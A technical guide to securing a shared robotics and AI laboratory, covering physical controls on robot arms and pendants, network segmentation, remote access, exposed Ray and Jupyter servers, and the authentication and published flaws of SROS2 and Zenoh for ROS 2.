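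Stouffer and colleagues advise leaving the keys of industrial controllers and safety systems in the "Run" position except during programming. Staff should remove the key after turning it to "Run", because anyone could turn a key left in the switch. The laboratory should also test what the switch blocks, because on some equipment a person may still be able to change a program over the network with the key in "Run".

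Storing the pendant in a locked cupboard removes the easiest way to reprogram an arm. It also removes the emergency stop button that most pendants carry, so the arm needs another one fixed nearby. A disconnected pendant should stay out of sight, because someone might grab it in an emergency and press a stop button that no longer works.

Removing a mobile robot's battery overnight prevents it from driving away or responding to radio signals. Researchers then have to refit the battery each morning, and lithium batteries need a storage and charging place that the university's fire officer accepts. The precaution fails if people leave the robot on its charging dock overnight for convenience.

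Switching a machine off at the mains blocks commands by every route, though restarting it takes time and sometimes requires recalibration. Standby is not enough for a server with a remote-management interface. A lockable power switch prevents an intruder from simply turning the robot on again. Before cutting the power, researchers should put the robot in a stable position, because an arm without brakes can drop and a legged robot can fall over.

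If an experiment has to move a robot overnight, the robot should work inside a fence whose gate stops it when opened. The safety controller should limit the robot's speed and workspace, and a named person should be on call. Nobody should be able to restart the robot remotely after a stop, because a remote operator can't be sure that the space is empty. IDEC, a maker of safety switches, lists local control, remote control and "single point-of-control" among the headings of ISO 10218-2:2025. Single point of control means that while one station controls the robot, no other station can start it.

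### Why anyone may stop the robot

An emergency stop should never be behind a lock or password, and visitors and cleaners need to be able to reach it as easily as researchers do. A stranger who presses it for no reason loses someone an afternoon's work, but a robot arm may crush somebody's hand while a student looks for a key. Stouffer and colleagues make a similar point about operators' screens, where typing a password can delay the response to an emergency.

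Unlike a delay in stopping a robot, a short delay in restarting it rarely hurts anyone, while a hasty restart can injure a person still beside the arm. Releasing the emergency stop should therefore only make a restart possible. An authorised person should then have to check the area and restart the robot with a separate action. Reprogramming can also require a key or login for the same reason.

### A shared laboratory with 40 badge holders

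Suppose a university laboratory has 40 badge holders, one robot arm, one mobile robot and one GPU workstation that trains AI models overnight. Six people have permission to reprogram the arm, and eight have a reason to come in at night. The laboratory might choose these controls:

| | Occupied day | Empty night |
|---|---|---|
| Door | All 40 badges work; the door locks whenever it closes | Eight badges work; campus security gets an alarm if the door stays open |
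| Robot arm | One of the six signs out the mode key and pendant | Main switch locked off; key and pendant in a locked cupboard |
| Mobile robot | Whoever booked it stays in the room | Battery removed and stored safely |
| GPU workstation | Individual accounts; screen locks after five minutes | Training continues; screen locked, disk encrypted, case locked and fixed to the desk |
| Emergency stops | Within everyone's reach | Left in place and uncovered |

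During the day the door does little to protect the arm, because 34 people who aren't allowed to reprogram the arm can enter the room. Controlling the mode key and pendant matters more. At night the workstation is the most exposed machine, because it has to stay on and contains the parts that are easiest to sell. Encryption would protect its data but not its graphics cards, so it also needs the locked case.

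The average number of former members whose badges still work is the number who leave each year multiplied by the average delay, in years, before the laboratory cancels their badges. If ten people leave each year, spread evenly, and the laboratory reviews its list once a year, the average delay is six months and about five former members can still get in at any given time. A monthly review cuts the average delay to half a month and the number to about 0.4. Setting each badge to expire when its holder's contract or course ends reduces the number further, and the review then only has to catch people who leave early.

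If fetching the key, pendant and battery and putting them away takes ten minutes a day, the routine adds up to about 37 hours over 220 working days. People will be tempted to skip it, especially when they expect to be back early the next morning. The laboratory can make one person responsible each evening for checking that the cupboard is locked, the arm is off and the battery is out.

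## Separating the laboratory network and allowing remote work

Locking up the teach pendant does little good if a visitor in the corridor can send the robot the same commands from a laptop. *Network segmentation* means dividing a network into parts and allowing only specified traffic between them. It prevents most outsiders from reaching a machine that someone has forgotten or set up badly.

### Dividing the network

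The laboratory first sorts the machines in its inventory into *zones*, which are groups with similar security needs. It then lists every connection that has to cross between zones, including which machine starts it and which port it uses. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* is joint guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and seven partner agencies for organisations that run industrial equipment. It recommends a written case for each connection, stating its purpose, the damage a break-in could do and the senior person who accepts the risk. A laboratory can write each case in a few lines, and often finds connections whose purpose nobody can explain.

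The network administrator then gives each zone its own range of addresses and makes a firewall the only path between zones. The firewall should block everything at first, and the administrator then allows the listed connections one by one. Running a normal experiment while watching the log of blocked traffic usually reveals a necessary connection that nobody listed, such as the one that synchronises the machines' clocks. Finally, someone should check from inside each zone that the forbidden connections fail.

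ROS complicates the firewall rules. The ROS 1 master has a fixed port, but other ROS 1 programs get their ports when they start, so an administrator can't list them in advance. DeMarinis and colleagues suggest a firewall that can parse ROS traffic. A simpler rule allows all traffic between one robot's address and its workstation's address. ROS 2 programs usually find one another by multicast (messages sent to a group of machines), which routers do not normally pass between zones. The laboratory therefore has to configure the programs with one another's addresses or run a discovery server.

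Segmentation does not protect machines in the same zone from one another. If five robots share a zone, an outsider who takes over one can reach the other four. A robot with two network connections can also undo the separation. The mobile robot in the example inventory has a cable to the laboratory network and joins the campus Wi-Fi, so someone who breaks into it over Wi-Fi is already behind the firewall. The robot needs a Wi-Fi network that belongs to the robot zone. NCSC warns that network diagrams may leave out an unsecured radio link, even though it is part of the network's edge.

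### Three designs

| Design | What it permits | What it costs | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated network | Robots and their workstations reach one another and nothing else | Someone has to carry in updates and carry out data; no remote work | ROS 1 robots, and new robots that nobody has checked yet |
| Firewalled robot network | Only the connections on the list | Someone has to maintain the rules and answer complaints when they block something | Most laboratories |
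| Robot on the campus network | Anyone on campus can try every service the robot offers | Almost nothing at first; every service on the robot then needs its own protection | A robot whose every service requires a login and encryption |

An isolated network is the easiest to understand because it has no firewall rules to get wrong. DeMarinis and colleagues describe a less strict version in which a proxy, an intermediary program, relays web browsing and important operating-system updates. People tend to undermine strict isolation when it gets in their way, for example by connecting a workstation to a phone's hotspot to download one package.

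Isolation or tight segmentation suits ROS 1 because it no longer gets security updates. The NCSC advises treating obsolete products as untrusted and segmenting them only as a temporary measure, with a date for replacing them. It also advises against using them as security controls, so an old ROS 1 workstation should not also serve as the laboratory's firewall.

A robot's own software firewall may be its only protection on the campus network. It can work well, but the protection is lost if someone reinstalls the operating system and forgets to set the firewall up again. DeMarinis and colleagues also recommend a software firewall on laptops that run ROS.

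### Why address translation is not enough

Many laboratories put their robots behind an ordinary wireless router with network address translation (NAT) and assume this protects them. When a robot opens a connection to the internet, the router replaces the robot's private address with its own and records the connection in a table, which it uses to send the reply back to the robot. An unexpected connection from outside matches nothing in the table, so the router drops it.

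NAT keeps out most casual scanning, but a single forwarding rule removes that protection for one port, and people forget such rules, as the Brown group did with its Baxter. On many home routers, a device can add a rule itself through a feature called UPnP. NAT also doesn't protect the machines behind a router from one another, so an infected laptop there can reach every robot.

Connections that start inside the network are harder to notice. NAT lets a robot connect to any address on the internet, and once the connection is open, commands can come back through it. The tunnel on some Unitree robots works this way.

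A firewall can address both problems by limiting a forwarded port to one known address and restricting which outside addresses the robot may contact. NCSC recommends that all connections with industrial equipment start from inside the network, because this avoids open ports at the edge. A manufacturer's tunnel also starts from inside, so for a robot this rule works only if the firewall blocks every outgoing connection to an address that is not on an approved list.

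### Working from elsewhere

A VPN makes a distant computer behave as if it were on the local network. It suits ROS because ROS programs open connections to one another on many ports and in both directions, and a VPN can carry them all. DeMarinis and colleagues report that the Open Source Robotics Foundation considered VPNs the best practice for securing ROS, and that every PR2, a two-armed research robot, came with a VPN already configured. For ROS 2, the laboratory should check that its VPN carries multicast, or else set the addresses by hand.

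When a researcher connects from home through a VPN, malicious software on their computer gets the same access they do. Many university VPNs also admit every student and employee, so a VPN connection shows only that someone belongs to the university. The laboratory should therefore let VPN users reach only the machines they work on, through personal accounts that require a second login factor and expire on a set date.

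An SSH tunnel carries traffic for one port through an encrypted remote login. DeMarinis and colleagues consider it generally insufficient for ROS 1, because the master may direct a client to many different addresses and ports. A tunnel works well for a notebook server, which needs only one port. The server can then accept connections only from its own machine, so remote users must log in through SSH to reach it. The administrator should also limit which ports each account can forward, because otherwise a user with one login may be able to connect to every machine in the zone.

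Rosbridge, the web gateway for ROS, also needs only one port. In 2018, DeMarinis and colleagues reported that it could withhold topics on a protected list and require clients to get authorisation from a separate server, which the laboratory had to set up. Rosbridge has changed since then, so a laboratory should check what its own version offers. Listing the topics that remote users may see is safer than listing those they may not, because any topic added later stays hidden until someone lists it. A gateway that shares camera images and joint angles but accepts no commands is enough for many collaborators.

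NCSC recommends placing such a gateway in a separate zone between the internal and external networks, so that someone who breaks into it does not immediately reach the equipment. It also recommends switching connections on only when people need them. Whatever the method of remote access, the robot must stop by itself if the link fails during a movement, because a remote operator can no longer stop it.

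### Letting strangers run code

A remote laboratory can also let people use its robots without giving them a live connection. The Robotarium at the Georgia Institute of Technology runs code that researchers elsewhere write for a group of small wheeled robots. Its director, Magnus Egerstedt, said in Georgia Tech's *Robotarium* that building and maintaining such a laboratory is too expensive for many people entering the field.

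Pickem, Glotfelter and colleagues (2016), in *The Robotarium*, describe how the prototype worked. People applied for access, and staff screened them by hand. Users tested their programs in a simulator on their own computers and uploaded them through a website. The server simulated each program again, by default 50 times, with random errors in the robots' movements, starting positions and camera readings. It added up the energy that the robots lost in collisions, *D*, and compared it with the largest acceptable amount, *D_max*:

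S = 1 − D / D_max

If this score and a similar one for each robot were positive, the program could run without further collision protection. All other programs ran behind a filter called a *safety barrier certificate*. For two robots a distance *d* apart that must stay at least *D_s* apart, the filter uses the quantity h = d² − D_s² and does not let it shrink faster than γh, where γ is a constant. If the robots are driving straight at each other, their combined speed *v* must satisfy

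v ≤ γ (d² − D_s²) / (2d)

Suppose *D_s* is 8 cm, γ is 1 per second, and a program commands both robots to drive at 5 cm per second. At a distance of 20 cm, the limit on their combined speed is 8.4 cm per second, so the filter slows each robot to 4.2 cm per second. At 10 cm, the limit is 1.8 cm per second, so each robot may move at only 0.9 cm per second. At 8 cm, the limit is zero. The filter always picks the safe command closest to the program's command, so it leaves the command unchanged when no collision is near.

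In one test, ten robots swapped places with the filter active. Programs from the University of Texas at Dallas and the University of Illinois also ran successfully, although their algorithms treated robots as points and did not avoid collisions. For security reasons, the prototype did not let users drive the robots remotely in real time.

Pickem and colleagues say their design prevents damage even from malicious users. This claim is convincing for collisions that the filter controls, but less so for programs that skip it, because malicious code might behave well in the simulator and badly on the robots. The filter also ran on the same server as the submitted code, so a program that escaped its restrictions might bypass the filter or even replace the robots' firmware, which the server could update over Wi-Fi. The consequences would still have been small, because each robot weighed at most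 60 grams and moved at up to 10 cm per second. A laboratory that lets remote users run code on a full-sized arm also needs a separate safety controller and a fence.

### AI computers that accept commands without a login

The computers that train and run AI models need the same protection as the robots, and attackers have already exploited them on a large scale. Ray, an open-source framework that spreads AI work across a cluster of computers, has to run whatever programs its users submit. Its developers warn in the documentation that anyone who can reach certain ports can run any code on the cluster. This weakness is listed as CVE-2023-48022, but no version fixes it outright because the developers consider it normal behaviour for software meant for closed networks.

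*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) documents a campaign of attacks on such clusters that was under way in November 2025 and may have started in September 2024. The attackers submitted jobs through the open interface and used the victims' processors to mine cryptocurrency. Some of their programs claimed only about 60% of a cluster's processors to make the owners less likely to notice. One hijacked cluster had more than a thousand computers and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. A compromised server elsewhere gave them access to 240 GB of compressed source code, AI models and datasets. The attackers also stole database passwords and used hijacked clusters to find more victims. When GitHub closed their account, they opened another within two hours.

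The researchers counted more than 230,000 Ray servers on the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign, which they reported in March 2024. That total includes decoys, and they do not say how many of the other servers the attackers had taken over. Their employer, Oligo Security, sells protection against such attacks. The job records and running programs they found on hijacked clusters are stronger evidence than the total. They say that many of the exposed servers belonged to start-ups and research laboratories, but they do not name a university victim or mention robots. Even so, an attacker who can run programs on a robotics laboratory's training cluster could run up a large electricity bill and may also be able to alter a model before a robot downloads it.

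Since version 2.52, Ray can require everyone who connects to provide a shared secret, called a token. The administrator turns this on by setting RAY_AUTH_MODE to "token" on every machine in the cluster. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns it on by default for local clusters, and version 2.61 extends this to all clusters. Upgrading to 2.59 does not guarantee protection, because a cluster that someone starts by hand on a machine without a token still runs unprotected and only logs a warning.

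Ray sends the token unencrypted over ordinary web connections, so the cluster still needs a VPN, an SSH tunnel or another form of encryption. The token does not expire, and everyone on the cluster shares it, so when a student leaves, the administrator has to restart the cluster with a new token and give it to everyone else. Lumelsky and Elbaz also recommend using a firewall and making Ray listen on one chosen internal address instead of on all the machine's network connections.

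Notebook servers, such as the widely used Jupyter, need similar settings. Jupyter normally accepts connections only from its own machine and requires a token or password. It becomes dangerous when someone turns off both protections to make remote work easier. For a group, JupyterHub gives each person a separate login.

Less is known about cluster schedulers, which decide when each job runs. Cheek looked for exposed copies of one scheduler, Slurm, but could not confirm any of the results and so makes no claim about it. The scheduler's ports should be open only to machines in the cluster and the computers people use to submit jobs.

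Many universities also have a *Science DMZ*, an area outside the main firewall for moving large datasets quickly. Cheek thinks these areas explain many of the exposed monitoring tools the study found. A laboratory that moves a server into one should first remove every service that the data transfer doesn't need.

The LeRobot policy server is the most direct link between an AI computer and a robot. Positive Technologies' *Lerobot · Lerobot · CVE-2026-25874* lists only versions before 0.6.0 as affected. This suggests that the July release fixed the flaw, but the listing comes from a third party, not the project. An SSH tunnel would keep strangers away from an affected server, but the flaw works in both directions, so an intruder on the AI computer could still use it to run programs on the robot's side.

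### A laboratory with four zones

Suppose a laboratory has two robots, each with its own workstation, and another workstation for AI models. The table shows which devices may start a connection. The firewall allows these connections, automatically lets replies through, and blocks everything else.

| From | To robots | To laboratory workstations | To campus | To internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | Nothing | ROS data to the robot's own workstation; camera images to the policy server; updates from the laboratory's update server | Nothing | Nothing |
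| Laboratory workstations | ROS data and remote login, each to its own robot | File copying between named machines | File storage and printing | Websites and software downloads |
| Campus | Nothing | Remote login for laboratory members on the VPN | The university decides | The university decides |
| Internet | Nothing | Nothing | The university's VPN; the university decides the rest | Not applicable |

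Ben, who runs the AI workstation in the example inventory, can still use his notebooks from home until 30 November. He connects to the university's VPN and then opens an SSH tunnel to his workstation. The notebook server is not open to the campus.

Workstations are the weakest point in the table because they can reach both the internet and the robots. Someone who opens a malicious attachment on a robot's workstation may give an outsider control of that robot. If the laboratory can afford it, people should read email and browse the web on a different computer, and the robot's workstation should reach only a short list of download sites on the internet. ROS also needs connections in both directions between a robot and its workstation, so a hijacked robot can attack the workstation.

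A visiting student who wants to record camera data on a laptop can instead use an account on a laboratory workstation or get a copy of the recording. The laptop belongs in the campus zone, where it cannot reach a robot. If the student plugs it into a spare socket in the robot zone, its traffic bypasses the firewall, and the table does not apply to it. The administrator should turn off unused sockets and require a network login on the others. A list of approved hardware addresses is weaker, because a laptop can copy the address of an approved machine.

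Because the robots have no internet access, a researcher downloads each manufacturer update to the update server, checks it, and lets the robot fetch it from there. If a robot accepts updates only directly from the manufacturer's cloud, the administrator can allow connections to the manufacturer's update address for an hour, with the motors unpowered unless the update needs them, and then remove the rule. During that hour, the firewall controls where the robot connects but does not check whether the update is genuine.

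A colleague presenting at a conference may ask the laboratory to open the ROS master's port so that they can drive a robot live. The laboratory should refuse, because a ROS 1 master has no login. The presenter can connect through the VPN instead, while someone in the laboratory stands by the emergency stop. Conference networks sometimes block VPNs, so the presenter should test the connection the day before and bring a recording in case it fails. If the audience only needs to watch the robot, a video call is enough.

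If the demonstration does need a temporary rule, for example to let the presenter reach a gateway that requires a login, the rule should admit only the venue's address and expire automatically. If someone opens a port for a two-hour demonstration and forgets it until a scan 30 days later, it stays open for 720 hours.

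## Allowing only authorised programs to command a robot

A firewall can let a workstation reach a robot, but it does not control which of the workstation's programs may move the robot. ROS does not control this by default either, so a program that can reach an unprotected robot over the network can usually send it commands as freely as the researchers' own software can.

### What an unprotected robot accepts

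The ROS 1 master accepts any program that connects. According to *SROS* (2016), ROS 1 also does not limit which topics a program may publish or receive, or which settings it may change. A stranger can also remove someone else's program from the system. Mayoral Vilches, Alzola Kirschgens and colleagues demonstrated this on a simulated robot in *Volatile memory forensics for the Robot Operating System* (2018). The removed program kept running, but the master notified the program's subscribers that it was no longer available.

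By default, ROS 2 programs do not authenticate one another either. Many laboratories give each group of programs its own *domain ID*, a number that keeps groups on the same network from mixing up their messages. Anyone can choose the same number, so it does not work as a password. *Investigating Security Threats in Multi-Tenant ROS 2 Systems* (Xia, Gao and Shi, 2025) describes a simulated office where a cleaning robot was not supposed to control the doors to two private rooms. A program on the robot adopted a door's domain ID and name prefix and could then operate the door.

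### Why ROS 1 is hard to repair

The protocols that ROS 1 programs use to talk to the master and to one another lack this check, so a small patch cannot add it. Every program would have to start proving its identity, including old ones that nobody maintains. In 2016, the SROS project tried to add the check by giving each program a certificate that listed its permissions. SROS could generate this list by monitoring a normal run. By 2022 nobody was actively maintaining SROS, and the official ROS releases had never included such extensions.

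An official fix is now very unlikely, because support for the last ROS 1 release, Noetic, has ended. Paid support can still patch individual faults, but the master will continue to accept requests from any program that can reach it.

Laboratories often move from ROS 1 to ROS 2 one program at a time, using a program called ros1_bridge to copy messages between topics of the same name in the two systems. Xia and colleagues tested a camera system in which SROS2 protected only the ROS 2 side. A program without permission to use the camera's topics still received the images and turned the picture upside down by going through the ROS 1 side. A bridge should therefore carry only the topics people need, and preferably no motor commands from ROS 1 to ROS 2.

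### How SROS2 checks a program

The checking itself is done by DDS Security, an extension of the DDS standard. SROS2 creates the keys and files that the extension needs. Mayoral-Vilches, White and colleagues (2022), in *SROS2*, describe the main parts, which a laboratory sets up in this order:

1. Someone creates a *certificate authority*, a key pair that the laboratory uses to sign other files. SROS2 has one authority for identities and one for permissions. Their private keys should stay on a computer that is not part of the robot.
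2. Each program gets its own key pair and an *identity certificate*, in which the authority confirms that a public key belongs to a certain name. Several programs can share one identity, and programs that run in the same process have to. SROS2 calls such a group an *enclave*.
3. The authority signs a *governance file* with rules for the whole system, such as refusing programs without a certificate and encrypting all topics.
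4. It also signs a *permission file* for each enclave, listing the topics that its programs may publish and receive.

When two programs first connect, they perform a handshake. Each sends its certificate, and the other checks the authority's signature on it. Because anyone can copy a certificate, each program must also sign a fresh random challenge with its private key.

The programs then need a shared secret, which they create through a method called Diffie–Hellman. In its simplest form, both sides know a number *g* and a large prime *p*, which need not be secret. One program chooses a secret number *a* and sends the remainder of g^a divided by *p*. The other chooses *b* and sends the remainder of g^b. Each raises the number it received to the power of its own secret, and both get the same result:

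(g^b)^a mod p = (g^a)^b mod p = g^(ab) mod p

An eavesdropper sees both transmitted numbers but cannot practically calculate the shared secret if *p* is large enough. *Robot Operating System 2* (2022) explains that the programs derive their encryption keys from this secret. They then encrypt their messages with AES-GCM, which also detects altered messages.

### Enforcing security or merely permitting it

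Setting ROS_SECURITY_ENABLE to "true" turns SROS2 on. If ROS_SECURITY_STRATEGY is also set to "Enforce", a program that cannot find its keys does not start. Otherwise, ROS 2 uses permissive mode, and the program starts without protection.

Suppose a student reinstalls the robot's software and forgets to copy the folder of keys. In permissive mode, all the programs start unprotected and find one another, and the experiment works, so nobody has a reason to suspect a problem. With "Enforce", nothing starts, and the student notices the missing keys within minutes. Permissive mode is useful while a group is setting up its keys, but it should not stay on afterwards.

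This setting has no effect on an outsider's own computer. Instead, the governance file keeps an outsider's program out by making the protected programs reject anything without a valid certificate.

### A camera, a planner and a motor driver

Suppose a mobile robot runs three programs. The camera program publishes images, the planner uses them to choose a speed, and the motor driver turns the wheels. Each has its own keys, and the laboratory writes down the following permissions:

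| Topic | Who may publish it | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images | Only the camera program | Only the planner |
| Velocity commands | Only the planner | Only the motor driver |
| Measured wheel speed | Only the motor driver | Only the planner |

If a program on a visitor's laptop sends the command "drive forward at 1 metre per second", the motor driver will carry it out unless SROS2 is on. With SROS2 on, the handshake fails because the laptop has no certificate from the laboratory, and the motor driver ignores the command.

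There is good evidence that this works on a real machine. In *Supply Chain Exploitation of Secure ROS 2 Systems*, Sakib, Martinez and colleagues (2025) tested a small self-driving research car whose camera, sign detector, controller and motor programs each had their own keys. A computer without keys on the same network could not see any of the protected topics.

If an outsider takes over the camera program instead, the handshake succeeds because the program's certificate is valid. But its permission file does not allow it to publish velocity commands, so the motor driver rejects them. The outsider can still send false images, which may cause the planner to make errors.

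A compromised planner is much more dangerous. It has a valid certificate and permission to publish velocity commands, so the motor driver accepts a command to drive at 1 metre per second. SROS2 checks which program sends a command but not whether the command is sensible, so it offers no protection against an AI planner that produces harmful commands through its normal program.

Sakib and colleagues obtained the keys to their own test car through a tampered software package and used them to send false data. The car braked on a clear path in one test, accelerated into a crash in another, and failed to stop at a stop sign in a third.

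The researchers recommend that programs check whether the values they receive are physically plausible. The motor driver in the example could limit every command to 0.3 metres per second. For a 50 kg robot that would otherwise move at 1 metre per second, the limit would reduce the energy of a collision (½mv²) from 25 joules to 2.25 joules. The planner could still steer the robot slowly into someone, and an outsider who took over the motor driver could remove the limit. The robot therefore also needs a safety controller.

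It also helps to let only one program publish each kind of command. Xia and colleagues point out that ROS 2 messages do not identify their sender to the programs that receive them. If both the planner and a joystick program could publish velocity commands, the motor driver could not reliably tell which of them had sent a command.

### Published flaws and what has changed

In 2022, Deng, Xu and colleagues published the most thorough public examination of SROS2, *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2*. They reduced the communication code from 1,283 elements to 89 and identified 23 key functions among them. They then built a formal model from these functions and used a program called a model checker to search it for violations of six security requirements. This method can find real flaws, but it can't show that there are no others.

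The researchers found four flaws, assuming an attacker who already controls one robot with valid keys.

Two of the flaws let a robot keep permissions that the laboratory has withdrawn. An old permission file still has a valid signature, so a hijacked robot can keep using it after the laboratory issues a new one. A running program also keeps its old permissions until it restarts, and a hijacked robot can avoid restarting it. The other two flaws reveal information. By default, SROS2 signed certain messages without encrypting them, so anyone listening to the network traffic could see which programs were communicating, even without keys. Some official example projects also had permission files that listed other programs' permissions, and people tend to copy such examples.

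Deng and colleagues tested the flaws in simulations of an airport, a clinic and a campus, and then on three TurtleBot3 robots. In the physical test, a robot with outdated permissions sent false positions on behalf of a second robot. The central planner then calculated a bad route, and the second robot drove into walls and other robots. When the researchers turned on the second robot's obstacle avoidance, it stopped instead of colliding, but it could no longer do its job because its sensor readings conflicted with its orders.

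In response, the ROS 2 maintainers added instructions to the development version of ROS 2 for revoking certificates by hand. Deng and colleagues noted that there was still no complete automatic solution. Three years later, Xia and colleagues wrote that an administrator had to either wait for an enclave's keys to expire or replace the security files on every device and restart the programs. The administrator cannot change the expiry date after handing out the keys. A laboratory should therefore check the date when it creates the keys, and choose an early one for visitors and temporary projects.

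Xia and colleagues also found that SROS2 ties permissions to a program's name. If the planner's keys leak, any program that uses the planner's name can use them. They also found that a program can start another that does not inherit its restrictions. The new program still needs valid keys to communicate with the protected programs, so this is most dangerous when it can read another program's keys. Each program should therefore run under its own user account or in its own container, with access only to its own keys.

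This precaution matters because robots often run other people's code. Xia and colleagues found that 45 of the 54 open-source ROS 2 projects they examined used packages from outside developers. They reported their findings to the ROS 2 maintainers, who acknowledged and discussed them, but the paper does not report a fix.

Data can also leak through a program that is allowed to receive it. If the planner in the example republishes the camera images on an unprotected topic for a display, anyone who can read that topic can see the images. Xia and colleagues found a similar leak in Autoware, an open-source system for self-driving cars, where a public display topic repeated restricted information about the vehicle's hardware and software.

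Using one certificate authority for both identities and permissions also creates a known flaw, described by Sakib and colleagues, that lets a program sign its own permission file and have other programs accept it. The lab should check that the two authorities have different keys, because separate file names do not guarantee this.

Tenable's vulnerability database entry *CVE-2024-29450* describes a serious fault in the access controls of ROS 2 Humble, but notes that several third parties dispute the fault because they saw no reasonable evidence that it exists. A laboratory does not need to give up SROS2 because of this entry.

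### What the network traffic still reveals

ROS 2 programs have to announce themselves before they can communicate. *Cybersecurity in the ROS 2 communication middleware* shows that whether a program answers a discovery message from an unknown sender depends on the DDS product it uses. Programs using Cyclone DDS answered one such message, revealing that they were running. Programs using Fast DDS did not answer, but the researchers warn that a differently constructed message could still find them.

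SROS2 can encrypt most discovery information, including topic names, but programs must send their first announcements unencrypted because they do not yet share a key. These announcements reveal at least that a DDS program exists and which address it uses. During the handshake, an eavesdropper may also be able to read the certificates and, in common versions, the permission files, so it is best to avoid revealing names such as "patient_room_camera".

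The leak caused by signing without encryption is listed as CVE-2019-19625 and CVE-2019-19627. Developers had written patches by 2022, but Deng and colleagues reported that the main version of ROS 2 did not include them. Whoever maintains the robot should check that the governance file requires encryption for discovery data and messages, not only signing.

Encryption also does not hide the timing and size of messages. Deng and colleagues noticed that DDS sends a separate copy of a message to each receiver. The copies have similar lengths and leave at almost the same time, so an observer can estimate how many programs receive the message. In their simulated clinic, they used leaked discovery information to follow the other robots' positions and work out which one was patrolling and which was making deliveries.

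### The cost in delay and computing power

Security slows communication because the programs have to encrypt and decrypt every message. According to Sakib and colleagues, earlier studies found that developers often turn the protection off because of the added delay and lower throughput.

Deng and colleagues measured the effects of SROS2 on TurtleBot3 robots with Raspberry Pi 3B+ computers, which are slow by current standards. Without security, a navigation task used 42.5% of the processor and an exploration task used 45.2%. Turning on SROS2 did not noticeably increase either figure. Adding an encryption layer that the researchers developed themselves raised the figures to 62.9% and 72.3% and delayed each message by about 4 milliseconds.

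The delay tests used messages of 8 to 4,096 bytes, sent 10 to 100 times a second. These sizes and rates are realistic for velocity commands, but an uncompressed colour image of 640 by 480 pixels takes up 921,600 bytes, 225 times the largest message tested. At 30 images a second, the robot would have to encrypt about 28 megabytes every second. The results are therefore a poor guide to the delay that encryption would add to a camera feed.

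Starting up also takes longer, because every pair of programs with separate identities has to complete a handshake. For *n* programs, the number of handshakes is

n(n − 1) / 2

The robot in the example needs three handshakes, but a robot with 40 programs needs 780. Putting closely related programs into one process reduces the number of handshakes, though those programs then share the same permissions.

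The delay a robot can tolerate depends on its task. Sabouri reports that four-legged robots adjust their balance 100 to 1,000 times a second, and a delay of 50 milliseconds can make one miss a step on the stairs. At 1,000 adjustments a second, each cycle lasts 1 millisecond, so the balancing loop should run in a single program or in the motor controller, without sending messages over the network.

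A laboratory can measure how SROS2 affects communication on its own robot by running the same experiment with it off and on, then comparing the longest delays and the number of lost messages. The longest delays are more informative than the average because a single late stop command can cause an accident. If images cause the delays or losses, the laboratory can set the governance file to require only a signature for the image topic and keep encryption for the others. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that the SROS2 tools make it difficult to configure authentication and encryption separately, so someone may have to edit the file by hand and sign it again.

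### Running ROS 2 over Zenoh

ROS 2 can also use Zenoh, a newer communication system, instead of DDS. Zenoh has been fully supported since the Kilted Kaiju release in May 2025. Programs normally find one another through a Zenoh router, a small program that usually runs on the robot. This avoids the multicast messages that make DDS awkward to use across separate networks.

DDS Security does not work with Zenoh, so a laboratory that switches to Zenoh has to set up its protection again. Zenoh can require a certificate from both ends of a connection and encrypt the traffic between them. Its access control lists can specify which certificate holders may publish or receive each topic. The ROS 2 version of Zenoh comes with a tool that converts an SROS2 policy into Zenoh settings.

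None of these protections is on by default. The access control list should deny everything it does not allow, because otherwise any new topic is open to everyone. Zenoh encrypts each connection separately, so a router that passes on a message can read it. An outsider who takes over the router may therefore see data that DDS Security would have kept encrypted until it reached the receiver.

Deng and colleagues argued in 2022 that replacing DDS alone would not remove the flaws they had found, because thece causes lay in the design of SROS2. Zenoh users will probably still have to replace old permissions and restart programs. There is little independent research on how well Zenoh's protections work on robots. It may be a good choice for a laboratory with a difficult network, but security alone is not yet much reason to switch.

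### Whether the keys are worth the work

Nobody seems to have counted how many laboratories use SROS2 or Zenoh's access controls, but indirect evidence suggests that few do. In the small survey of ROS users described earlier, 26% had invested in protecting their robots, according to Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues. Those users had not necessarily turned on SROS2. Sakib and colleagues write that the complexity of configuring SROS2 and its effect on performance have discouraged people from adopting it.

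Setting up SROS2 takes considerable work. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tried it on a simulated TurtleBot3 with common navigation software. The SROS2 tools can monitor a running robot and generate a first list of permissions, but they record only one moment and can miss brief requests. Researchers then have to restart the robot with the permissions in force, see which requests it blocks, and correct the list, sometimes over several rounds. SROS2 also had no dedicated tool for copying the keys to the robots safely, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues identified the renewal of certificates and keys as a weakness.

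Research code makes this harder because it changes often. If a group adds or renames topics twice a week, and each change takes 15 minutes to authorise, sign and copy, the work takes 22.5 hours over 45 weeks. People will be tempted to allow every program to use every topic, or to turn security off before a deadline, and they may then forget to turn it back on.

A separate network is often enough for a single robot whose computers are connected by cable in a locked room, if everyone with access to the network is allowed to drive the robot. It is the main option for ROS 1. It may also be the only practical option for a bought robot whose built-in programs cannot use the laboratory's keys, because programs that require a certificate would not communicate with them.

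A separate network gives much weaker protection when several groups share it, when robots use Wi-Fi, or when visitors bring their own laptops. It also does not stop a compromised camera program on the robot from sending motor commands. In these cases the laboratory should use SROS2 as well, particularly if the robot is strong enough to injure someone. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* treats a VPN around ROS 2 traffic as another layer of security. A VPN is easier to manage than SROS2 because it needs keys only for each computer, but it does not distinguish between programs on the same computer.

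A laboratory can start with one enclave for all the programs on a robot and another for those on its workstation, and allow both to use all topics, instead of setting separate permissions for every program. This takes only two sets of keys, and new topics do not require any changes. It keeps out the visitor's laptop but does not stop a compromised camera program from commanding the robot. Once the software is more stable, the laboratory can give the motor driver its own enclave and restrict which programs may publish velocity commands. This restriction covers the most dangerous topic, and researchers can still rename the others freely.

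## Checking a bought robot before connecting it

A laboratory decides what its own programs accept, but a bought robot comes with programs, accounts and radio links that the manufacturer chose, and the manual may not mention all of them. Whoever takes delivery should find out what the robot does before connecting it to the laboratory's network, because a hidden connection into the robot can also lead to every machine the robot can reach. The check has seven steps:

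1. Ask the supplier about updates, accounts, radios and cloud services.
2. Start the robot on an isolated network.
3. Record what it contacts.
4. Change or disable the default accounts.
5. Close the radios and tunnels that nobody needs.
6. Install the updates.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 5 after this update and every later one.

The first recording comes before the update so that the laboratory can see what the update changed.

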